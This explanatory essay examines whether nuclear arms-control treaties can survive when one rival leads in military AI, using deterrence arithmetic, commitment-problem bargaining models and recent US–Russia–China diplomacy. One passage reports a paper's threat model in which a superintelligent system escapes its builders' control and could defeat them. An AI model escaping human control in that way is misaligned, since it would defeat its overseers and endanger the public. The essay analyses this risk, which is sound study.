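# Nuclear arms-control treaties when one side leads in AI

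## Nuclear treaties, retaliatory forces and what an AI lead means

A nuclear arms-control treaty is an agreement in which states limit their nuclear weapons and accept some way of checking that the limits hold. The main ones were between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later between the United States and Russia, which together own most of the world's warheads. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence, and some are further along than others. New START's negotiators did not have to deal with this, but anyone negotiating a replacement will. Can two nuclear rivals still make a treaty that both want to keep when one of them (the leader) is ahead of the other (the laggard) in military uses of AI? The pairs that matter most here are the United States with Russia and the United States with China.

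### Why rivals accept limits

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A government considering one has to estimate how many of the rival's weapons would survive. Missiles in silos sit at known coordinates, so an attacker with enough accurate warheads can aim at each one. Missile trucks can move and hide, bombers can take off on warning, and submarines at sea are very hard to find. If a few dozen warheads survive and reach their targets, the attacker loses its largest cities, and hardly any war aim is worth that. When both sides are exposed in this way and know it, the situation is called mutual vulnerability.

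Both superpowers accepted limits because each was vulnerable to the other, and a state that can already retaliate gains little from more warheads. New START followed this logic, according to *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews with former negotiators and officials by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Each country already had enough weapons to threaten the other, so each could meet its security aims under a cap. A cap also helps protect each side's remaining weapons, because its rival has fewer warheads to aim at its silos and bases.

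Small-scale cheating also matters less under these conditions. If each side may deploy 1,550 warheads, a party that hides 50 more still cannot disarm the other. So verification, the process of collecting evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping a treaty, can miss small violations as long as it detects a breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. It must do this within the response window, the time a state has to detect the breakout and answer it before the advantage becomes decisive.

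Missile defences disturb this arrangement because even defences that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a disarming strike. A state that fears this will want more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited such defences. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, credits the treaty with reducing the incentive for a race between offence and defence.

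### What New START contained

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. Article II, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, gave each side seven years to meet three limits: 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers combined; 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers; and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the launcher limit was meant to prevent breakout, in which a party keeps a large reserve of empty launchers and then fills them quickly.

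New START's counting rules left out many warheads. Each warhead mounted on a missile counted individually, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that warheads in storage did not count at all. The United States could therefore comply with a limit of 1,550 while owning more than twice that number.

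To check compliance, each side relied first on its national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors it could use to monitor the treaty without entering the other's territory. Each side could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The rest of the system existed largely to fill that gap. The parties regularly exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their forces and notified each other of changes. They also shared telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors visited bases eighteen times a year to check the declarations against what was there. The negotiators had also agreed on the inspectors' equipment, which CFR reports could include flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

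Two other provisions mattered as much as the inspections. Officials could raise ambiguous cases in a standing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, before they became public accusations. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, which include satellites. This promise was useful beyond the treaty because states also depend on satellites for early warning of attack. CFR notes that with the promise gone, analysts who see an early-warning satellite go blind could suspect that an attack is underway.

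### How it ended

Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. His conditions for returning were an end to US support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and the United Kingdom in arms-control talks. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States did the same.

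Russia kept roughly to the numerical limits for three years with nobody inspecting, which suggests that it had its own reasons to do so. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though the department's 2024 report judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. With only national technical means to rely on, the United States could be little more precise than "may have exceeded", and such estimates become less precise with time. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that commanders who face a wider range of possibilities will "probably ask for more stuff".

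In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". Washington sent no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), and Trump publicly rejected the offer on the day the treaty expired. He called New START "badly negotiated" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*) and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in its place.

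Both countries can now add warheads to missiles that they had only partly loaded. Estimates by the Federation of American Scientists give a sense of the response windows involved:

- Bombers are the fastest. The United States has up to 800 weapons available for them and could load hundreds within days or weeks.
- US submarines could realistically take on another 400 to 500 warheads over many months, as each boat returns to port.
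- The US ICBM force could go from 400 warheads to a maximum of 800, but part of that would take several years.
- Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers.

Neither country has announced such a build-up. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Duma on 11 February that Russia would hold its force levels steady for now if the United States did the same. Press reports said negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reached an informal understanding, but the US official Christopher Yeaw denied knowing of one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

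### Talks since the expiry

The US government considers a treaty with Russia alone out of date. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made this case in an essay the day after New START expired. According to the summary in the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), he argued that China's rapid and opaque nuclear expansion has changed the strategic environment and that US restraint would bind only the United States. Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno added that a new agreement must cover all Russian nuclear weapons as well as the Chinese build-up. China replied that its arsenal is nowhere near the size of the US and Russian arsenals and that it would not join disarmament negotiations "for the time-being".

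The figures below show why both positions are easy to hold. They come from *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026), which draws on US government documents and, for part of the Chinese launcher count, on Lewis's own estimates.

| | Warheads in the stockpile | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (September 2023) | 659 (September 2022) |
| Russia | about 4,600 (US estimate, 2026) | 540 (September 2022) |
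| China | more than 600 (US estimate, 2026) | about 492 (2025) |

China is on pace to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A three-way deal on warheads would require either the United States and Russia to make deep cuts or China to accept permanent inferiority, and verifying it would take inspections beyond anything China has accepted. Launchers would be easier to limit, because all three states are under the old New START ceiling of 700 and satellites can count missiles and bombers. Lewis therefore proposes that each president simply pledge to stay below that number as long as the other two do. He concedes that this would not stop China from moving towards parity in warheads.

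Trump has raised nuclear arms control with Xi Jinping at least twice this year. After a state visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May, he said he had presented a "denuclearization" proposal and received "a very positive response". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. In September, US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the two governments were discussing China's arsenal and a US allegation that China tested a nuclear device in 2020. Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty met in New York in October, but none of the five has described the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

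On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, published by the Chinese state agency Xinhua as *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The other promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, though this omission alone is weak evidence of a change in policy.

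Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov played the meeting down the next day, saying that it might become a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among the three countries, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). On 25 November the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three foreign ministries would carry on with the topics the leaders had discussed, according to *Ушаков* (2026) in the Russian tabloid Life.ru. As of early December, the United States still had no negotiations underway with either country in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). None of the public proposals from these months would limit military AI.

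### What a lead in AI consists of

Ryabkov also said that day that it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms are appearing, as reported in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). In May, a joint statement by Xi and Putin, quoted in Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026), had called Trump's planned system of ground- and space-based missile interceptors a threat to strategic stability. Both governments worry about technologies that can weaken a nuclear force without the other side adding warheads, and AI may do this in several ways at once.

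Some of these channels affect existing weapons. Intelligence software can sort through satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and undersea recordings faster than human analysts, so it might find missile trucks or submarines that were previously hidden by the volume of data. Better targeting shortens the time between finding a launcher and striking it, which gives a mobile launcher less time to move away. AI-assisted cyber operations could look for weaknesses in the networks that carry warnings and launch orders. AI could also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to the warheads.

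The other channels work over a longer period. A state that uses AI to design and test weapons faster will develop the next sensor, interceptor or missile sooner, and one that uses AI to raise factory output can build more of them. Neither advantage appears in a comparison of today's arsenals, but both affect how the two sides will compare in ten years.

A better AI model does not by itself give a country any of this. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology whose military effects depend on organisations. The advantage goes to armed forces that build AI into their training, doctrine and routines, and armed forces absorb new technology slowly. This is somewhat reassuring for negotiators, because the capabilities they bargain over should change over years rather than months. It also makes the size of a lead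 hard to measure from outside. Perry World House describes China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States, so whichever of the two is behind may be only slightly behind, or may be ahead in some uses. Russia is more clearly behind.

### Why a warhead limit does not restrain it

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how an AI lead and a warhead limit interact. Suppose a state has *W* warheads when an attack comes. A share *s* of them survives, a share *c* of the survivors receives a valid launch order, and a share *p* of those gets through the enemy's defences. The number that land in retaliation is then

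*R* = *W* × *s* × *c* × *p*

New START capped the number of warheads (*W*). Intelligence and targeting affect the share that survives a first strike (*s*), cyber operations affect the share that can still be launched (*c*), and missile defence affects the share that gets through (*p*). In an example with invented values, a laggard at the old limit has 1,550 warheads, *s* is 40%, and *c* and *p* are each 90%, so about 500 warheads land. If the leader's progress lowers the three shares to 20%, 70% and 60%, only about 130 land, even though the laggard still has 1,550 warheads and nobody has violated the treaty. For a force of 600, roughly China's size, the same change reduces retaliation from about 190 warheads to 50.

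These values are only for illustration, and analysts disagree strongly about whether AI could change the real ones this much. Even 50 warheads would be a catastrophe for any country. But a treaty cap would block the laggard's most obvious response to falling survival rates, which is to build more warheads. In the example above, it would need almost 6,000 to get back to where it started. The cap also limits the leader's warheads, and an attacker who has found every silo and truck still needs enough weapons to hit them. The cap therefore helps keep *s* high while AI lowers it, and the net effect depends on how the leader would attack. A limit on nuclear warheads would not cover conventional missiles or cyber operations, for instance.

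New START did little to limit the other terms. It did not restrict missile defence programmes, except by barring both sides from converting missile launchers to hold interceptors, and it had no provisions on software or data analysis. Satellites can count silos and bombers, but a program that picks out missile trucks in satellite images can run in any data centre, and copying it leaves nothing to photograph. Faster research and greater industrial output are even further outside the treaty's scope, yet they affect breakout, because a state that can build quickly needs less time to turn a violation into an advantage.

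This leaves three questions in dispute. The first is whether a treaty would last. The leader might sign in good faith and find in a few years that it could do better without limits, and a laggard that foresees this has reason not to sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal would benefit both sides, but one of them will later have reason to break it. The second is what the laggard stands to lose if it accepts a cap while its retaliatory force becomes easier to attack, or if it refuses one and enters an arms race against a richer and faster opponent. The third is whether AI could also help a treaty work, by making violations easier to detect without inspectors on the ground and by making promises harder to break.

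## The case for a treaty before the gap widens

People who favour an early treaty see the commitment problem as a reason to hurry. They think the two sides should agree on limits now, while the laggard can still bargain. The strongest version of their argument is that an early treaty also benefits the leader, because a laggard that expects to fall far behind might attack before that happens, and the war would hurt the leader too.

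### What enemies can agree on

Part of this argument dates to 1961, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which gave the field its working theory. They thought a government should pursue arms control for the same reasons that it buys weapons, though many people at the time saw disarmament as the opposite of military strength. *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes them as writing that the relationship between armed enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway.

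Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, explains how two peaceful governments could end up in a war neither intended. If the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, each government has to worry that the other will strike, which is itself a reason to go first. Each therefore gains if striking first becomes less rewarding for both, even if it loses some of its own ability to strike first. Both also gain from fewer false alarms and from not buying weapons that cancel each other out. Schelling wrote that these common interests do not depend on "trust and good faith". He thought that two governments might find them more easily if they admitted their distrust.

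Military AI affects all of these interests. Software that finds mobile missile launchers makes striking first more advantageous. Faster planning and warning systems can leave officers less time to recognise a false alarm. Competing to build better sensors and decoys may cost both sides a great deal without much changing the balance between them.

Schelling's idea of arms control was also flexible enough to suit two unequal powers. An agreement could allow more weapons of a kind that is hard to destroy. It did not have to be signed, either. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped nuclear tests without a signed agreement, each abstaining as long as the other did. He also thought broad packages would be easier to balance than single measures, because the advantages each measure gives one side tend to cancel out. For example, a leader might accept limits on its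 missile defences in return for inspections that the laggard would otherwise refuse.

He also saw that the reasoning behind such agreements goes out of date quickly, a problem that AI makes worse. Both sides might welcome a satellite as a source of warning and find a year later that it helps an attacker choose targets.

A more basic objection is that the leader may not accept being vulnerable. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that the early arms controllers treated the two sides as interchangeable. By their logic, each side should want the other's nuclear forces to be safe from attack, and should therefore accept that its own cities are exposed, though they rarely said that Soviet forces should be safe. Some American strategists rejected the idea outright, because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe and a threat to escalate would not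 seem credible if Soviet forces could always retaliate. Jervis answers that the threat would still be somewhat credible because limited wars can get out of control. But mutual vulnerability may be the best that equals can get, and an AI leader will be tempted to reject it, as those strategists did, because it may think it can escape.

Schelling did not always put stability first. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he advised President John F. Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to signal resolve and raise the level of risk. A government can have aims that outweigh the interests it shares with its rival. The side that leads in AI therefore probably needs a reason of its own to want a treaty.

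### Why a coming power shift can start a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments fight. War is destructive, so two governments that can foresee the likely result should be able to agree on something similar beforehand and avoid the damage. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning everything in dispute, and each side's losses from a war would equal a tenth of the value in dispute. A then expects a net 50% from fighting, and B expects 30%. Any division that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than a war.

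Fearon finds two convincing answers. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they have reasons to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, and this second answer is the one relevant to AI.

A power shift is a change over time in how well each side would do in a war. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, and the declining state would like to believe it, but both know the promise will be worthless once the balance has changed. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even if it does not expect an attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, in Fearon's words. This can happen even when neither government is aggressive and the two sides understand each other perfectly and agree about who is gaining.

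Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of general war partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the prospect of decline made them readier to gamble. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war.

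In a rivalry over AI, the leader is the rising state and the laggard is the declining one. The leader does not have to be stronger today, because much of its advantage may still be in laboratories and pilot projects, while the laggard's missiles already work.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. In each of two periods, perhaps this decade and the next, the leader and the laggard can either peacefully divide something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region, or fight over it. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes everything in both periods. The leader's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 in the second.

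If the laggard fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 2. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so the laggard expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 and the leader expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

If the laggard waits, its chance of winning a war in period two will be only 0.2, so fighting then would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it. The leader will know this and offer it no more than 0.1. The most the leader can give in advance to make up for this is all of period one, which is worth 1. The laggard therefore gets at most 1.1 by waiting, which is less than the 1.3 it can expect from attacking now, so it attacks.

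This result is bad for the leader too. The leader would gladly promise the laggard 0.3 in period two, which would bring the laggard's total to 1.3 and leave the leader with 0.7 instead of 0.5. But once period two arrived, nothing would stop the leader from offering only 0.1.

Now suppose a treaty limits the sources of the leader's new strength, so that the leader's chance of winning rises only to 0.5. A war in period two would then bring the laggard 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the leader has to offer it at least that much. If the laggard also gets 0.9 in period one, its total is 1.3, the same as from fighting. The leader gets 0.1 and then 0.6, a total of 0.7. If the leader adds 0.05 to the laggard's share in period one, both sides do better than they would in a war.

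| | Laggard's total | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard attacks in period one | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| The laggard waits, with no treaty | at most 1.1 | at least 0.9 |
| A treaty holds the leader's later chance to 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| The same treaty with a slightly larger share for the laggard | 1.35 | 0.65 |

The treaty can prevent an attack while still letting the leader grow stronger. In this example, it would only have to cap the leader's later chance of winning at 0.6, double its current chance. The laggard would then not gain by attacking, because it could count on 0.3 in period two and could receive all of period one.

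The treaty works where a promise of moderation fails because it restricts what the leader will be able to do. Under a promise alone, the leader can still grow strong, and the laggard has to trust it to show restraint. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit the sources of its new strength, or even to transfer some of them, because this may prevent an attack on it. He sees the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains.

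A treaty could also compensate the side that is behind in AI. The leader might accept a higher ceiling for the laggard's missiles, or limit its own missile defences, so that the laggard could still retaliate after AI had made its launchers easier to find. An equal cap on warheads would not by itself preserve the laggard's ability to retaliate.

The timing matters because, in period two of the example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and little to fear, so it has no reason to give anything up. The laggard can obtain limits only while it is still strong enough to hurt the leader if they fail to agree.

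The leader might still break the treaty, however. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Its main concern is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals without fear of unacceptable retaliation. A state with such a lead could ignore any earlier treaty, and the post gives a probability above 50% that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain one. In the example, the treaty fails if the leader can secretly move from 0.5 to 0.8 before the laggard can respond. Signing early therefore helps only if the laggard can detect a breakout in time to respond, or if something else makes the treaty hard to break.

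### How much depends on the numbers

The example assumes that each side loses only 0.1 by fighting a war. If each side loses 0.5 instead, the laggard expects only 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 from attacking now. The leader can prevent the attack by giving the laggard 0.9 in period one, even though the laggard will get nothing in period two. The leader's total is then 1.1, the same as with the treaty. With the other numbers unchanged, the laggard attacks only if it would lose less than 0.4 by fighting.

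A nuclear war would do far more harm than this, probably enough to outweigh everything in dispute for either side. The first version of the example therefore describes a laggard that expects to keep the war limited, perhaps to cyber operations or conventional strikes, or expects a future so bad that it will accept enormous risks. If neither is true, the threat of a preventive attack gives the leader little reason to sign.

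Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general test for when no peaceful bargain can work, even if the laggard gets the best terms that the leader can credibly promise. Those terms are limited because the leader will never accept less than it could get by fighting. War follows if the amount the leader can secure by war rises from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting now.

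In the example, both quantities are 0.2. The leader can secure 0.5 by fighting in period one and 0.7 by fighting in period two, and a war in period one would destroy 0.2 in total. By Powell's test, the laggard is therefore indifferent between fighting and waiting. The example has it clearly prefer to attack only because it follows Fearon in assuming that the leader will dictate the later terms. If the leader's chance of winning in period two were 0.85, the laggard would attack under either assumption.

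Powell also works through a version in which the rivalry never ends, both sides are patient, and a war permanently destroys a share *d* of everything in dispute. Peace becomes impossible when the leader's chance of winning jumps in one period by more than

*d* / (1 − *d*)

If a war would destroy a tenth of the total value, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough to rule out a peaceful bargain. If it would destroy a third, the jump has to exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half, the jump has to exceed 100 points, which cannot happen. So when a war would destroy at least half the total value, some peaceful bargain always exists in principle, however much AI changes the balance. The two sides might still fail to find it, and the laggard might get very poor terms.

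The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose AI raises the leader's chance of winning by 50 points and a war would destroy a tenth of the value. Powell's model predicts war if the change comes all at once, but if it comes in five steps of 10 points, no step crosses the threshold for war. Perry World House's point that armed forces absorb new technology slowly therefore weakens this argument for a treaty. A sudden advance in AI that armed forces could use at once would strengthen it.

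First-strike advantages can produce a power shift within a single crisis. Fearon compares a state's chance of winning if it attacks first with its chance if it waits for the other to attack. If the difference is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division can hold, because one side will always gain by attacking. With costs of 0.1 each, a difference of more than 0.2 is enough. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, since a government that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself. European governments held extreme views about the advantages of attack in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a large first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. An AI system that finds mobile launchers could also make disputes harder to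 settle, and if so, a treaty that protected the laggard's launchers would make the leader safer too.

The hardest part of the argument is showing that the leader would prefer a treaty. As the table shows, the leader does best when the laggard waits, getting at least 0.9, against 0.7 with the treaty and 0.5 in a war. A leader that weighs only these outcomes will therefore sign if it thinks the laggard is more likely than not to attack. That assumes the leader gives away all of period one. If the two sides instead divide period one according to their present strength, the leader gets 1.2 when the laggard waits, and it prefers the treaty only if it puts the chance of an attack above about 70%. Few governments would think an attack that likely from a nuclear-armed rival they had deterred for decades.

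The laggard has every reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so the leader has reason to discount what it says. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japanese leaders knew how good their army was and had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia. But Russia would not have believed mere announcements, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the ability to do so. Russian leaders thought their side was much stronger and refused to make concessions, and the two countries went to war. A laggard with a secret way to disable the leader's data centres would be in much the same position as Japan.

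### Costs of racing and accidents

If the leader does not expect an attack, its reasons to sign have to come from the race itself, and the simplest is money. Powell describes a second way rational states can end up at war, this time without a shift in power. A state has to keep paying for arms to deter a rival, and if this burden exceeds the expected cost of a war that would end the rivalry, one side may prefer to fight. President Dwight Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence instead, and war became a much worse alternative once the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own. The arms spending is now mainly a waste that both sides could reduce.

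The savings may still have to be large before the leader will sign. In the version of the example where a war costs 0.5, the treaty left the leader's total at 1.1, so any saving would make it worthwhile, but this assumes the leader takes everything in period two. If the two sides instead divide each period according to their strength at the time, the leader gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 without a treaty and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 with one. The treaty would then have to save the leader at least 0.3 in racing costs and accident risk.

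*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball's September editorial for the Arms Control Association, focuses mainly on the risk of accidents. Kimball argues that governments can no longer treat the dangers of AI and of nuclear war separately. AI shortens the time commanders have to think and may present them with a ready-made list of responses that leaves out better ones. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

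Kimball wants the main nuclear states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their experts could also discuss automated "firebreaks", safeguards in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to move away from plans that require prompt nuclear retaliation, and to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. These proposals would not cap warheads or slow the development of AI in general.

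A leader could accept most of this without giving up its lead, since an accidental nuclear war would be as bad for it as for the laggard. The exception is prompt retaliation. A state confident that its submarines and missile trucks will survive can wait before it responds, but a laggard that fears losing them has more reason to launch quickly. The laggard may therefore need some protection for its forces before it can agree.

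### The argument from loss of control

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most ambitious case that the leader should want an agreement, though the agreement it proposes would restrict the development of superintelligence rather than nuclear weapons. The paper accepts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argues that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. They are that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

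If a rival believes that the American project will soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it has a strong motive to attack data centres or chip factories while it still can. It might use cyber operations or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely given the size of the data centres and the risk of spies. Or its rivals might think that they could still win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety.

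A state that got past this stage could lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its maker if it got out of control. The system's abilities would also have to grow very fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and democracy might not survive.

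Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two numbers, since their text says that a state should race if its rival does.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

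They also give an example that shows how a rational government could decide to race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that regards both outcomes as equally disastrous will build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, which would require good but not perfect monitoring.

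The 11% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a state which races alone gains only 2. If it gained 9.5, it should hold back only if it thought the other state was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If it gained more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did. So the disagreement is over how much the leader expects to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman assume a small gain because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A government that believes it can stay well ahead, keep control of its systems and deter an attack in the meantime would expect to gain much more and see little reason to sign.

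## The case for keeping the lead or threatening sabotage instead

A leader that does not expect an attack can keep its advantage and decline to sign a treaty. Some American analysts think the United States should do this with AI, and the US government has set conditions for new nuclear limits that China has so far refused. Other analysts expect the side that is behind to respond by threatening to sabotage the leader's most advanced AI projects, and they think this threat could restrain the leader without lengthy treaty negotiations.

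### Why the leader might refuse limits

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes any agreement with China to limit AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, published it in July and again in its journal.

They expect China to cheat. American law would oblige US companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure nobody in China did. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in AI models and the chips that run them, so a rule that slows everyone would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet and Russian record on arms control, which they call extremely poor. They add that a treaty can leave the honest side knowing less about the restricted weapons than the cheater.

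A treaty would be hard to defend if China were certain to cheat, but a government's decision to cheat depends partly on its chance of being caught and on what happens if it is. Suppose the laggard would gain 3 from a violation that went unnoticed and lose 1 if the leader caught it in time. It would then cheat unless the chance of detection was above 75%. If it would lose 3 instead, that threshold would fall to 50%. A treaty can therefore work with weaker monitoring if the penalty is heavier. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, so better monitoring would not have saved that treaty.

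Russia suspended its participation in New START but kept roughly to the treaty's numerical limits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rival always cheats when it can. But RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026) reports that Thomas Wright, a National Security Council official under President Biden, thinks the United States should not have kept to the limits without demanding that inspections resume.

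Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument is that AI cannot be counted and capped as missiles can. One model might do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the part of the article containing this argument.) They say what matters is who has the chips, factories, engineers and electricity.

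This is an argument against treaties on AI, and it barely applies to treaties on nuclear weapons, because states can still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. A leading state persuaded by it could accept a cap on launchers or warheads and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The lagging side, whose missiles would be getting easier to find, would probably want something in return.

Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. They admit that enforcement has gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted US chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough to enforce a treaty,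 they will also have trouble enforcing a ban. Unlike a treaty, though, a ban doesn't need China's consent, and it can slow China down even if some chips get through.

Meanwhile, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible, so that it keeps "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", meaning better weapons and the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. The danger is that if China expects this to happen, it has a reason to act now, before its position worsens. This is the commitment problem again, and they do not explain why China would wait.

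### The demand for a three-way treaty

The US government is open to nuclear limits but wants them to cover China as well as Russia. According to RFE/RL, Secretary Rubio set out three principles in his February essay: arms control must include more than two countries, it must not ignore violations, and the United States must negotiate from a position of strength, with a modernised arsenal.

In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) make a similar case from outside government. They note that China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and call two-party frameworks "structurally inadequate" for a world with three nuclear superpowers. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* adds that the old treaties assumed two rivals of roughly equal strength, whereas China and Russia are now aligned.

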